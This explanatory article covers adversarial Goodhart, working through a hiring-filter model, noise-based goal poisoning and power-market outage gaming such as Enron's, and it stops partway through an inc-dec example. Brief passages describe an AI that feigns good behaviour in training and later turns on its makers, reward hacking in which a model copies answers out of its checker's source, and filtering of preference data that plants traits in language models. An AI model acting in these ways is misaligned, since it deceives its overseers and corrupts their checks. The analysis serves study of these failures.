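# Adversarial Goodhart: how one system can exploit another that optimises a known metric

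## What is adversarial Goodhart?

Adversarial Goodhart is a way of exploiting someone who makes decisions by maximising a known measure. The exploiter predicts what the decision-maker will choose and changes the situation beforehand so that the choice benefits the exploiter. The standard example comes from power markets. In many of them, software decides which plants run and sets the price of electricity by solving an optimisation problem whose criteria every company in the market knows. A company that owns several plants can close one for maintenance when losing its output will make the software set a high price for power from the others. The company has then in effect picked the price, even though the outage is real and the software works as designed.

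A decision-maker's *goal* is what it wants, whether or not anyone can measure it; for the operator of the grid, that is reliable power at the lowest true cost. Its *metric* is the measurable stand-in that it optimises in place of the goal, here the total cost that the software computes from the companies' offers and the available equipment. The *decision rule* is the procedure that turns inputs into choices. It can be very simple, such as accepting every option whose metric reaches some threshold. The *victim* is the system whose predictable optimisation someone exploits, and the *manipulator* is the party that exploits it. (Other authors write "regulator" for the victim, and "agent" or "opponent" for the manipulator.)

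### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The name comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, choosing whichever measure of money had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls, in a text that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

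The line caught on anyway, and people came to use it for several different things. At the end of 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, tried to pull them apart. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, distinguishes four mechanisms by which a metric fails once someone optimises it, and illustrates each with basketball:

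- *Regressional.* The metric equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest metric also means choosing a lot of noise. Height does help in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who stood only 6′3″.
- *Extremal.* Very high values of the metric turn up in circumstances unlike the ones in which it tracked the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
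- *Causal.* The metric and the goal go together, but pushing on the metric does not move the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball.
- *Adversarial.* Optimising a metric gives other people a reason to tie their own goals to it, which breaks its tie to the original goal. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party whose goal differs from the decision-maker's, whereas regressional, extremal and causal failures can occur with the decision-maker alone. In Garrabrant's model, the two goals conflict because they draw on the same resources. Garrabrant also considered adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind the original law, and Goodhart's later work is consistent with that view. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a prediction algorithm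 that is trained on unmanipulated data and then applied to people who alter its inputs, at some loss to themselves, because they know it will be used to assess them.

### From one regulator to many optimisers

David Manheim, who had done policy work on high-frequency trading, then joined Garrabrant to turn the post into a paper. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave the variants simple mathematical models and split the adversarial one into subtypes. They left the adversarial variant the least finished of the four and wrote that there were "clearly further dynamics worth exploring". Manheim continued exploring them in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, a draft he posted for comment, where he criticised the joint paper for relying too heavily on a picture of one regulator facing one agent.

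*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the finished version of the definition. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when one AI system alters or optimises its surroundings and "uses the expected optimization of a different victim agent" to take over the outcome. The electricity example is Manheim's, with the energy company Enron as the real-world precedent. He explains that the manipulator can plan because it knows how the victim will optimise.

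Manheim lists five ways in which systems that each optimise a metric can fail because of one another:

1. *Accidental steering*: several parties together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not foresee, as when fleets in separate regions each catch a tolerable amount and the whole fish population collapses.
2. *Coordination failure*: parties with compatible goals clash, as when scientists spend on competing for grants what they could have spent on research.
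3. *Adversarial optimisation*: an opponent seeks out the cases where the victim's model of the world performs badly or serves the opponent, as when a chess program picks the openings that its rival plays worst.
4. *Input spoofing and filtering*: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence from it.
5. *Goal co-option*: an opponent controls the computer that the victim runs on or relies on, and changes its objective, its data or its output.

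The power company's planned outage is a case of adversarial optimisation. In his draft, Manheim classified an attacker who finds a quirk in the victim's objective and uses it to redirect the victim under goal co-option, along with attacks on the victim's computer. The finished paper puts this case under adversarial optimisation. This makes more sense because a manipulator can exploit a quirk in a metric without touching the machine that computes it.

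### When the victim pays for the metric

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart by whether the victim offers an incentive. In *adversarial misalignment*, the victim offers none. The manipulator has a goal that the victim does not know about or does not guard against, and it acts on the situation first, knowing that the victim will then select by its metric.

In a *cobra effect*, the victim pays other people to raise its metric. The payment makes the metric part of what they want, and they raise it in a way that the victim had overlooked and that does nothing for the victim's goal. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and locals bred cobras to collect it.

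The story is almost certainly false. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces it to Madras, where the government began paying for dead snakes in 1872, paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million of them in a year, and cut the scheme back in May 1873. That September, a newspaper reported an allegation of cobra breeding but cast doubt on it. In 1887, naturalists consulted by the government of Bombay called breeding in captivity for the reward "highly improbable". The society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, and it credits the term "cobra effect" to a 2001 book by the economist Horst Siebert. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the story only as a "supposed situation". The mechanism is sound, even though the story is not good evidence for it.

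The victim's options depend partly on whether it offered a reward for the metric. An official who learns that people are breeding cobras can stop paying for them, but a grid operator has no such bounty to withdraw. It pays the company for electricity, but it never offered a reward for driving up the computed cost, and the company cares about that cost only because the operator's decision depends on it.

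### Reward hacking, false data and intrusion

Adversarial Goodhart is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, because of either a flawed reward or a bug in the environment. In the usual example, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) repeats, an AI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly through the same checkpoints, collecting points, and never finished the race. This case has only one optimiser, which games the objective its own designers gave it. It would become adversarial Goodhart if a second player who knew about the looping arranged the course so that the boat obstructed a third player.

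Writers now often use the term without making this distinction. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), the adversarial variant covers any optimiser that actively exploits the gap between its metric and the true objective. The example is a model that reads the source code of the program checking its work and copies out the expected answers. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the variant similarly, crediting the taxonomy with separating harmless drift from "optimization that seeks the gap". It is reasonable to want a word for this, but the broader meaning leaves out the distinctive feature of the power market example, where one party bases its plan on a forecast of what another party will optimise.

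Some cases are borderline. Garrabrant's own examples include a superintelligent AI that behaves well throughout training and turns on its makers once it is strong enough. The makers select by a metric (good behaviour in training), and the AI has a separate goal and exploits their selection. Whether a model that games its training counts as adversarial Goodhart therefore depends on whether it has a goal beyond the score.

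Manheim also separates adversarial optimisation from input spoofing, which relies on false data, and illustrates the difference with two examples from finance. Both involve "momentum ignition", starting a price movement so that other traders will join it. In the first, the manipulator makes genuine trades, so the market really has changed and the victim misreads the change. Manheim classes this as adversarial optimisation. In the second, the manipulator posts orders that it intends to cancel at once, so the victim reacts to demand that never existed. Manheim classes this practice, which is illegal, as input spoofing. By the same test, Garrabrant's basketball players, who lie about their height, are spoofing an input, so his original category was wider than what Manheim's power company does.

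Intrusion is further away still. Someone who can rewrite the victim's objective or replace its output has no need to predict it.

In the pure case of adversarial Goodhart, the attacker therefore only needs to take real actions and correctly predict how the victim will respond. Every reading that reaches the victim can be accurate and every computer secure, so checks for forged data or break-ins won't detect the attack.

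### Leaders and followers

Game theorists call this kind of interaction a leader-and-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a course of action, and the follower sees the commitment and chooses its best response. The victim is the leader, because it fixes its decision rule in advance, and the manipulator is the follower. The company is still the follower even though it takes its plant offline before the software computes a price, because it is responding to a rule that was set long before.

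Credit scoring is an everyday example. Gamba and Hennesy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, consider a lender who publishes a scoring formula. From data on past borrowers, who had no reason to game anything, the lender learns that a borrower's true score is *a* + *bx*, where *x* is some figure from the borrower's accounts and *a* and *b* are constants. Future borrowers see the formula and can inflate the *x* they report, at a cost. If a naive lender keeps using the old constants, they will no longer fit the new borrowers, unless *b* is zero, meaning the figure never mattered.

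A lender who acts as the leader anticipates the borrowers' response when choosing the formula. Suppose each borrower can either report *x* truthfully or add a fixed amount *d* to it. If *b*, the weight the old data suggest, is small, the lender does best to give *x* a smaller weight, which discourages inflation. If *b* is large enough, the lender may do better to give *x* a larger weight, so that everybody inflates by the same *d* and the lender can subtract it. For instance, if the weight stays at *b*, lowering the constant to *a* − *bd* gives (*a* − *bd*) + *b*(*x* + *d*) = *a* + *bx*, which is the true score.

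Gamba and Hennesy's borrowers doctor a reported number, so this is not a pure case of adversarial Goodhart. It does show what a leader can gain from foresight, which the typical victim lacks. Manheim observes that many systems treat the behaviour of others as random noise or assume that no adversary exists.

### Is "adversarial" a real category?

Critics of the taxonomy have complained that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. They have also complained that it does not match its neighbours: the regressional, extremal and causal variants describe statistical or causal relationships between a metric and a goal, while the adversarial one describes agents and what they are up to. Others would fold it into something more general. Mateusz, in *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, treats it as just one way for the world to differ between the time when a decision-maker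 learns how things work and the time when it acts. A commenter on *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, Manheim's summary of his own paper, called adversarial misalignment a special case of the principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the trouble that arises when someone acts on your behalf with interests of their own. (That seems a better description of the cobra effect. The power company was never acting on the grid operator's behalf.)

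The complaint that adversarial Goodhart is too broad was fair when Garrabrant's post was the only account of it. Readers can't learn much about what to look for from a category that includes both basketball players lying about their height and an AI taking over the world. Dividing the cases by incentive, and then into Manheim's failure modes, addresses much of the complaint.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the manipulator works through the other three statistical mechanisms rather than a fourth of its own. It can create extremal effects, worsen the regressional error that is always present, or intervene on what causes what. Suppose a firm hires whoever scores highest on a test, and an agency wants to place weak candidates there. The agency could send people whose scores vary widely between sittings, since a few of them will score far above their ability by luck (regressional). It could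 coach candidates only in the test (causal). Or it could find an unusual type of question that separates the very top scores, and send people who happen to be good at it (extremal). Garrabrant points out that an adversary can tamper with a few extreme cases more easily than with all of them, which suggests that a firm is easier to manipulate if it accepts only the very highest scores.

The agents belong in the definition because they determine which options the error affects. Ordinary noise affects good and bad options alike, so Garrabrant advises someone who faces only regressional error to keep choosing the option with the highest metric, which is still the best bet. The same advice can fail badly against a manipulator, who has arranged the options expecting the victim to follow it.

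## How can a manipulator profit from a selection it does not control?

A manipulator that cannot touch the victim's decision rule may still be able to influence which options reach it. Manheim and Garrabrant built a small model of this and named it after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. Manheim later reused the model under the name "adversarial optimization theft". It has two lines:

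- victim's metric = victim's goal + *X*
- manipulator's metric = manipulator's goal × *X*

Here *X* is everything other than the goal that affects the victim's metric. The manipulator learns the victim's metric and discards options that score badly on the manipulator's own metric. The victim then keeps the remaining options that score well on the victim's metric.

To illustrate the multiplication, suppose a firm hires on a test score and an agency sends it candidates. The firm wants ability, but the score is ability plus *X*, where *X* is exam technique, which is no use to the firm. The agency wants the firm to hire people who will be loyal to the agency and send it business later. The agency's metric is loyalty times exam technique.

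Manheim and Garrabrant give no numbers, but we can calculate some from the model if we assume that ability, loyalty and technique are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The firm hires everyone who scores at least 2.

### With no manipulator

The score is the sum of two independent standard normals, so it has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. About 8% of candidates reach the cutoff of 2. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, the average of the values above a cutoff *c* is *s* × φ(*c*/*s*) / (1 − Φ(*c*/*s*)), where φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the share of its area below *x*. With *s* = √2 and *c* = 2, the average score above the cutoff is 2.64.

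Ability and technique contribute equally to the score, so the firm's hires average 1.32 on each, half their average score. This is ordinary regressional Goodhart. The firm gets good people, but they are only half as good as their scores suggest. Loyalty is unrelated to the score, so the agency gets hires with an average loyalty of 0.

### A loose filter

Now suppose the agency drops every candidate whose loyalty and exam technique have opposite signs. This leaves loyal people with good technique and disloyal people with poor technique. The two groups are equally common and their loyalties cancel out, so the average loyalty of the list is still 0, and the agency has gained nothing yet.

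The firm then hires the high scorers. About 96% of the people who reach the cutoff have above-average technique, and on this list everyone with above-average technique is loyal. Their loyalty averages 0.80, the mean of the upper half of a standard bell curve. The other 4% average −0.80, so the agency gets an average loyalty of 0.96 × 0.80 − 0.04 × 0.80, or about 0.74.

The agency benefits only when both filters are applied. Its own filter makes loyalty correlate with technique, so when the firm's filter removes people with poor technique, it also removes the disloyal people.

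The firm loses nothing, because the agency's filter does not change the mix of candidates. Loyalty is as likely to be positive as negative at every level of technique and ability, so the filter removes half of the candidates at each level. The firm's hires still average 1.32 in ability and 2.64 in score, and 8% of the list still reaches the cutoff. The firm could audit every score and follow every hire for years without finding a difference. The list is half as long, but the firm would notice only if it knew how many candidates the agency had started with.

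A manipulator can therefore use a victim without harming it. If the filter is loose and the manipulator's goal is unrelated to the victim's, the metric works exactly as well as before. This doesn't quite fit the definition in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, in which the adversary breaks the link between the metric and the victim's goal. Nor does it quite fit Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that the manipulator's selection makes the metric less useful to the victim.

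### A strict filter

An agency that wants more can keep only the candidates whose loyalty multiplied by technique is at least 1, which is about a tenth of them. Average loyalty among the firm's hires then rises to about 1.25, and their average ability falls to about 1.01.

The firm loses this time because the strict filter favours extreme technique. A candidate with a technique of 0.5 needs a loyalty of at least 2 to stay on the list, and only about 2% of people have that. With a technique of 2, a loyalty of 0.5 is enough, and 31% have that. The list therefore fills with people whose technique is far from average in either direction. When the firm picks the high scorers, it gets people who reached the cutoff through technique and needed less ability.

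| What the agency keeps | Share of candidates kept | Average score of hires | Average ability (firm's goal) | Average loyalty (agency's goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Loyalty × technique at least 0 | 50% | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| Loyalty × technique at least 1 | 10% | 2.75 | 1.01 | 1.25 |

The average score of the hires goes up slightly while their ability goes down. The share of the list that reaches the cutoff nearly doubles, from 8% to 15%. A firm that judged the agency by test scores alone would conclude that the agency had improved.

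### How the victim's selection creates the proxy

Before the firm selects anyone, loyalty has zero correlation with the agency's metric, the product of loyalty and technique, because a high product is as likely to come from two negative numbers as from two positive ones. Among candidates who reach the firm's cutoff, technique is nearly always positive, so a high product nearly always comes with high loyalty, and the correlation is about 0.87. Manheim calls the manipulator's metric "a purely parasitic choice" because it is useless as a proxy for the manipulator's goal until the victim has made its selection.

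Both papers allow *X* to have any mean, yet state that the manipulator's goal and its metric are initially uncorrelated. That is true only if the mean is zero, because with a standard normal goal, the covariance between the two equals the mean of *X*. If most candidates already had good exam technique, loyalty times technique would be a fair guide to loyalty, and the agency could profit from its own filter without the firm's help.

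The manipulator also does better when the victim is more selective. Suppose the firm hired everyone with a score above 0, which is half of all candidates. Only three quarters of those hires would have above-average technique, and the agency would earn 0.40 instead of 0.74. As the firm raises its cutoff, the agency's earnings rise towards 0.80.

If the agency can see each candidate's loyalty, as assumed here, it would earn more by selecting on loyalty alone than by using the product. Sending everyone with positive loyalty would earn it 0.80 rather than 0.74, and the firm would again lose nothing. Sending only the most loyal tenth would earn it about 1.7, far more than the strict filter does.

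Either product filter hides the agency's favouritism. An auditor could detect a list made up of loyal people by measuring their loyalty, but the list that comes out of either filter has an average loyalty of zero, so the same check would find no tilt. The evidence is the correlation between loyalty and technique, which is about 0.64 after the loose filter. To see it, the auditor would need to measure technique separately from ability, which the firm's test can't do. The model is therefore best read as a proof that this kind of hidden gain is possible, rather than as a description of what an unconstrained manipulator would do.

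### A filter that plants a trait in a language model

Language model training provides a real example of influence by filtering alone. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary preference dataset, the kind developers use to train models to be more helpful. Each entry has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers only chose which entries to keep, without adding or changing any.

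To choose the entries, the researchers gave a language model an instruction, such as to always respond in Spanish. They calculated how much the instruction raised the probability of each entry's preferred answer relative to its rejected one, and kept the entries with the largest increases. Then they trained another model on this subset, without the instruction. The trained model answered in Spanish, even though the dataset contained none. The same method made models favour a particular animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler, and it worked across different model families.

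This happens because nearly every entry leans very slightly towards or away from any given behaviour, even an unrelated one, and training adds up these leanings. In lecture notes on the work, also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) point out that inspecting entries one at a time is therefore misleading, since each can look harmless while the total carries a strong signal. Likewise, no single candidate on the agency's list is suspicious.

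This method only partly matches the Campbell's law model. The developer who trains on the data is learning from it rather than picking the best entries, so in Manheim's scheme this would be input filtering. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tried the method alongside other ways of building innocent-looking datasets and found that subliminal methods like this one worked better for instilling preferences than for open-ended behaviours.

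### Goal poisoning: making the metric noisier

In Manheim's other model of adversarial optimisation, *adversarial goal poisoning*, the manipulator wants the victim to choose badly. Each option has a true value *x*, which the victim wants to be high and the manipulator wants to be low. The victim sees only a score, equal to *x* plus random noise whose amount depends on a second variable, *y*. The manipulator can see both the score and *y*, and it favours cases where *y* is large, so that noise contributes more to the highest scores.

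*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is unbiased. To see how much the victim loses to noise alone, suppose it picks the highest-scoring of 10 options whose true values are independent standard normals. With perfect measurements, it would get 1.54 on average, which is the expected value of the highest of 10 standard normal draws (Smith and Winkler, 2006; reproduced in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*).

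If the noise has standard deviation σ, the scores have variance 1 + σ², and the highest of the 10 scores averages 1.54 × √(1 + σ²). The true values account for 1/(1 + σ²) of that variance, so an option's expected true value is its score divided by 1 + σ². The victim's pick therefore has an expected true value of 1.54 / √(1 + σ²).

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average score of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
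|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 4.87 | 0.49 |

When a manipulator raises the noise from 1 to 3, the victim loses more than half of what it was getting. But the average score of the pick more than doubles, so the victim's metric alone would indicate a large improvement.

However, if the noise is equally large for every option and unrelated to the true values, even a huge amount can only reduce the victim to picking at random, which gives an average of 0. To push the victim below that, the manipulator has to choose which options get more noise. Suppose five options are each truly worth 1 and the victim measures them exactly. The other five are each worth −1, and the manipulator has given their scores noise with a standard deviation of 3. About 77% of the time, at least one of the bad options scores above 1 by luck, and the victim takes it. Its picks are then worth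 −0.53 on average, which is worse than picking at random.

Noise can also help a manipulator whose options are no worse than anyone else's. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models a chooser who takes the highest-scoring candidates from two groups. The groups have the same spread of true quality, but one has noisier scores. If the chooser accepts fewer than half of all candidates, it takes too many from the noisier group, and if it accepts more than half, it takes too few. Either way, the average quality of its selection is lower than if it had accepted the same share of each group. An agency that wants its candidates hired would therefore do better to send ones with erratic scores when the firm accepts fewer than half, and ones with steady scores when it accepts more.

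The normal distribution is a fairly optimistic assumption here. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage from optimising a metric depends critically on the tails of the gap between metric and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When the gap has long tails, optimising the metric can work against the goal.

### Do sellers really add noise?

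Economists have studied something close to goal poisoning in consumer markets, where the buyer is the victim and the product's complexity is the noise. *Competition and Consumer Confusion* (Laibson and Gabaix, 2004) models buyers who judge products with some error and sellers who can choose how large that error is. The sellers make their products "inefficiently confusing", and those with the lowest quality and the highest costs do so the most. Sellers add even more complexity when the market is more competitive.

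Confusion isn't a reliable sign of a bad product, though. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (2023) models buyers who gather imperfect information. The designer of a good product may make it more complex so that buyers rely less on that information, while the designer of a bad one may simplify it and hope that errors in the information favour it. The two papers differ on who adds complexity because they make different assumptions about how confused buyers behave. Noise helps the bad seller if buyers still go by their own noisy impressions, but it can help the good seller if they fall back on what they believed beforehand.

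### What the models leave out

These models leave out the cost of finding candidates. In practice, the manipulator would have to pay that cost even for the candidates it discards. For each candidate the firm hires, the agency has to find about 13 with no filter, 25 with the loose filter and 64 with the strict filter. Whether the extra loyalty is worth the expense depends on how much each candidate costs to find.

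They also assume that the manipulator knows *X* for every option. The loose filter works fairly well without exact knowledge, because it uses only the sign of *X*. If the agency had the same one-in-five chance of misjudging whether each candidate's technique was above or below average, it would still gain about 0.44, and the firm would still lose nothing. The strict filter needs much better information.

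Both models cover only one round, and a longer relationship would probably favour restraint. Under the strict filter, the firm's new hires score better than the old ones but turn out to be less able, so a firm that reviews its hires has a reason to change the test. It has no such reason under the loose filter. The agency gains less per hire from five rounds at 1.25 than from nine rounds at 0.74.

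The loose filter is harmless only because the firm uses a fixed cutoff. A firm that fills a single vacancy with the highest scorer on the list would do worse with a shorter list. The highest scorer among 10 candidates has an expected ability of 1.09, which would fall to about 0.82 if the filter cut the list to five.

Finally, the victims never adapt, though real ones sometimes do. In the experimental markets of *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* (Fehr and Wu, 2025), sellers could complicate products with add-ons that created no extra value, but the practice proved fragile because buyers disliked complex products and avoided them. But knowing about the noise may not be enough. A victim that learns that all 10 of its scores have noise with a standard deviation of 3 can divide each score by 10 to estimate the true value without inflating it. It will no longer be disappointed, but it will pick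 the same option and still get 0.49, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

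## How can a power company move the prices that grid software computes?

A grid operator has to match electricity production to consumption at every moment without overloading any line. Power plants send the operator offers stating how much they can produce and at what price. Software then looks for the *dispatch*, the plan of which plants run and how much each produces, that meets demand at the lowest total cost. This is mostly a *linear programme*, a problem in which the total cost and each quantity subject to a limit are sums of the unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number.

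Suppose a city needs 500 megawatts (MW) for one hour. One company owns two plants in the city, A and B. A rival owns a third, C. A transmission line brings in cheap power from outside.

| Source | Capacity (MW) | Cost of one megawatt for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Line from outside | 300 | $20 |
| Plant A (the company) | 150 | $40 |
| Plant B (the company) | 150 | $60 |
| Plant C (the rival) | 100 | $200 |

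If *L*, *A*, *B* and *C* are the amounts the city takes from each source, the software minimises 20*L* + 40*A* + 60*B* + 200*C*. The four amounts must add up to 500, and none may exceed its capacity. When everyone offers power at cost, the software buys 300 MW from the line, 150 MW from A and 50 MW from B, for a total of $15,000.

The solver computes the prices along with the dispatch, so nobody at the operator chooses them. The *locational marginal price* at a point of the grid is the cost of supplying one more megawatt there. In the city the price is $60, because the line and plant A are already full and one more megawatt would have to come from B. Outside the city it is $20. The line's limit also has a price, $40, because one more megawatt of capacity would save that much by replacing power from B with power from outside.

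Each plant in the city receives $60 per megawatt-hour, whatever it offered. The company makes $20 on each of A's 150 MW, or $3,000 an hour, and breaks even on B. (Real software also has to deal with start-up costs and minimum running levels. Operators make extra payments to cover these, which the bank JP Morgan later exploited.)

### A profitable outage

Now the company reports that B is down for maintenance. The software fills the gap with 50 MW from C, and the price in the city rises to $200. The company loses no profit from B, which was only breaking even, and makes $160 on each of A's 150 MW, or $24,000 an hour.

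The city's bill rises from $30,000 to $100,000. Of the extra $70,000, only $7,000 pays for costlier generation, and $21,000 goes to the company. The operator collects the other $42,000, because the city now pays $200 for each of the 300 MW it imports while the generators outside still receive $20. The company's profit is therefore a poor measure of what its manipulation costs everyone else.

Manheim's version of the example covers planned maintenance on power lines as well as plants. If B stays open and maintenance halves the line's capacity to 150 MW, both of the company's plants run at full output and C again supplies the last 50 MW.

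| | Price in the city | Company's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available | $60 | $3,000 |
| Plant B closed | $200 | $24,000 |
| Line at half capacity | $200 | $45,000 |

A company that only owns plants would need some influence over the line's maintenance schedule to bring this about. Otherwise it is just lucky.

Closing B is profitable because the next plant, C, is much more expensive. If C cost $61, the outage would earn the company only an extra $150. The company also needs other output to sell at the higher price, so an owner of B alone would gain nothing. Economists call the ability to move a price through one's own decisions *market power*.

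Whether closing B is profitable also depends on the company's earlier sales. Suppose the company had already sold 200 MW at a fixed $60 under a long-term contract. With B closed, it would have to buy the missing 50 MW at $200 to meet the contract, leaving it $7,000 worse off than if it had kept B running.

The company could earn even more without an outage by offering B's power at $199, just below the rival's cost. B would still supply the last 50 MW, the price would be $199, and the company would earn $30,800. But market monitors look for offers like $199 from a plant that costs $60, and an outage would leave no such bid for them to find.

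### Enron and the Las Vegas plant

Enron, Manheim's real-world precedent, became notorious for its trading during California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001. On 16 January 2001 an Enron trader named Bill phoned a Las Vegas power plant that Enron controlled and asked an employee to "get a little creative" and find a reason to shut down. The employee suggested maintenance, "like a forced outage type thing", and Bill called it a good plan. The next day the plant was off for several hours, while rolling blackouts cut power to about half a million homes and businesses in northern and central California. The conversation appears in transcripts that a Washington State utility obtained for a legal fight with Enron, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron's Power Plant Rigging*.

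The plant produced only 52 MW, and the transcripts do not show how far its absence moved the price. But Enron had contracts that gave it control of 3,500 MW in August 2000. If it sold all of that at the market price, each extra dollar per megawatt-hour would have been worth $3,500 an hour. The software would have received a true report that the plant was unavailable. The lie was about the reason for the outage, which would have mattered only to a person checking up on it.

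Other Enron tactics relied on false statements to the operator. An internal memo from 1998 describes a "PHONY import", in which the operator would call to say that Enron's schedule was out of balance, and traders would promise to correct it while planning to do nothing. In Manheim's scheme this is input spoofing. From May 1999 Enron also used strategies close to inc-dec gaming, where a trader helps to overload a line and is then paid to relieve it, according to *Strategisches Verhalten bei marktbasiertem Redispatch* (Palovic, Brandstätt and colleagues, 2022), a review of international experience.

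Three Enron traders pleaded guilty to fraud charges related to manipulating the California market, the Los Angeles Times reports, so Manheim is wrong to write that Enron did all this "(legally)". Manheim cites a newspaper article from May 2002, before the pleas. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices wholesale power markets in the United States, recommended that Enron give back almost $1.7 billion in profits from improper trading since 1997. A grand jury also indicted another company, Reliant Energy Services, and four of its managers over an alleged scheme to shut plants and force up prices. The pleas don't settle whether it is illegal to choose the most profitable week for maintenance that a plant needs.

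The Enron case also doesn't fully match the worked example, because Enron's traders exploited a cruder system than the one Manheim describes. California at the time had a few large price zones and dealt with congestion inside them separately. It didn't adopt *nodal pricing*, which sets a locational marginal price at each point of the grid, until 2009.

How much they contributed to the crisis is disputed. The Hertie School's *Study EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming*, which summarises research by the economists Lion Hirth and Ingmar Schlecht, lists gaming among the causes. Palovic and colleagues reply that, according to most of the literature, the crisis happened because the companies that supplied households had not locked in their purchase prices and so had no protection when the market price soared.

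### Do owners time their outages?

Transcripts like Enron's are rare, so economists look for evidence of strategic outages in the data. An innocent breakdown also raises the price, so a correlation between outages and prices is not enough. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk (2019) therefore used only the price changes caused by temperature in the Swedish market. Cold weather raises the price by raising demand, but ordinary Scandinavian cold should not break a power plant. If failures were purely technical, these price changes would have no effect on them.

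Producers near the margin, like plant B, based their decision to report a failure partly on the price, and were more likely to report one when the price was high. An owner with a single plant would want to do the opposite, since high prices are the best time to be running.

In the German-Austrian market, higher prices went with more unusable capacity at marginal plants only for failures that researchers had classed as strategic. This counts against the innocent explanation that plants may break down more often when prices are high because they work harder. Planned maintenance, the subject of Manheim's example, also seems to respond to incentives. At nuclear plants in the Nordic market between 2011 and 2013, it varied with how strongly a cut in output would move the price.

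These are patterns across many outages. They can't identify a particular outage as a sham, and they leave open how much customers overpaid.

Regulators sometimes catch individual owners. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* records that the energy company Terra-Gen agreed in April 2026 to pay a penalty of $4.95 million and return $681,007. FERC had investigated whether Terra-Gen evaded instructions to reduce output at two units in California by disconnecting them from the operator's automatic control or claiming unjustified outages. Terra-Gen admitted breaking the operator's tariff and FERC's market behaviour rule, but neither admitted nor denied manipulation.

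### Two markets for the same power

The worked example has one market, but most operators run at least two. Some plants need many hours to start, so a *day-ahead market* sets schedules the day before delivery. A *real-time market* then corrects them close to delivery, when the operator has better information about demand, wind and breakdowns.

The two stages do not always model the grid in the same way. In the United States, every deregulated market now takes the main transmission limits into account the day before. Holmberg (2024) explains in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it* that most of Europe uses *zonal pricing*, in which the day-ahead market sets one price for a whole zone, often a country. In its classic form, this market ignores every transmission line inside the zone. The resulting schedule may be physically impossible, in which case the operator has to fix it by *redispatch*,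 telling plants on one side of an overloaded line to produce less and plants on the other side to produce more.

PyPSA's *Redispatch Example*, a tutorial for an open-source grid model, illustrates how much a zonal market can leave out. The cheapest dispatch of the German grid for one hour costs €301,000 when the model respects every line's limit, and €214,000 when it divides the country into a northern and a southern zone and ignores the lines within each. The grid can't carry out the cheaper plan, so the €87,000 difference is not a real saving. A second calculation then adjusts the zonal schedule until the grid can carry it out.

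In reality, Germany has only one price zone, which it shares with Luxembourg. *Zonal vs. Nodal Pricing* (2024) discusses one forecast that, if the zone were split, prices in the north and south would differ by about €10 per megawatt-hour in 2030. Under a single price, that difference appears later, in the redispatch, and traders can predict it.

### Selling power that the grid cannot carry

A company without market power can exploit this gap. Suppose a windy region has more power than it needs, and the only line out of it will be full tomorrow. The day-ahead price for the whole zone is $50 per megawatt-hour, but the surplus will push the real-time price inside the region down to $20. A gas plant in the region costs $70 per megawatt-hour to run.

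If the plant's owner went by its costs, it would stay out of the market, since $50 does not cover $70. Instead the game goes as follows:

1. The owner offers 100 MW day-ahead at a very low price. The auction accepts the offer and pays the zonal price of $50, or $5,000 for the hour.
2. The schedule now sends 100 MW more towards a line that was already full, so the operator asks plants in the region to cut their output.
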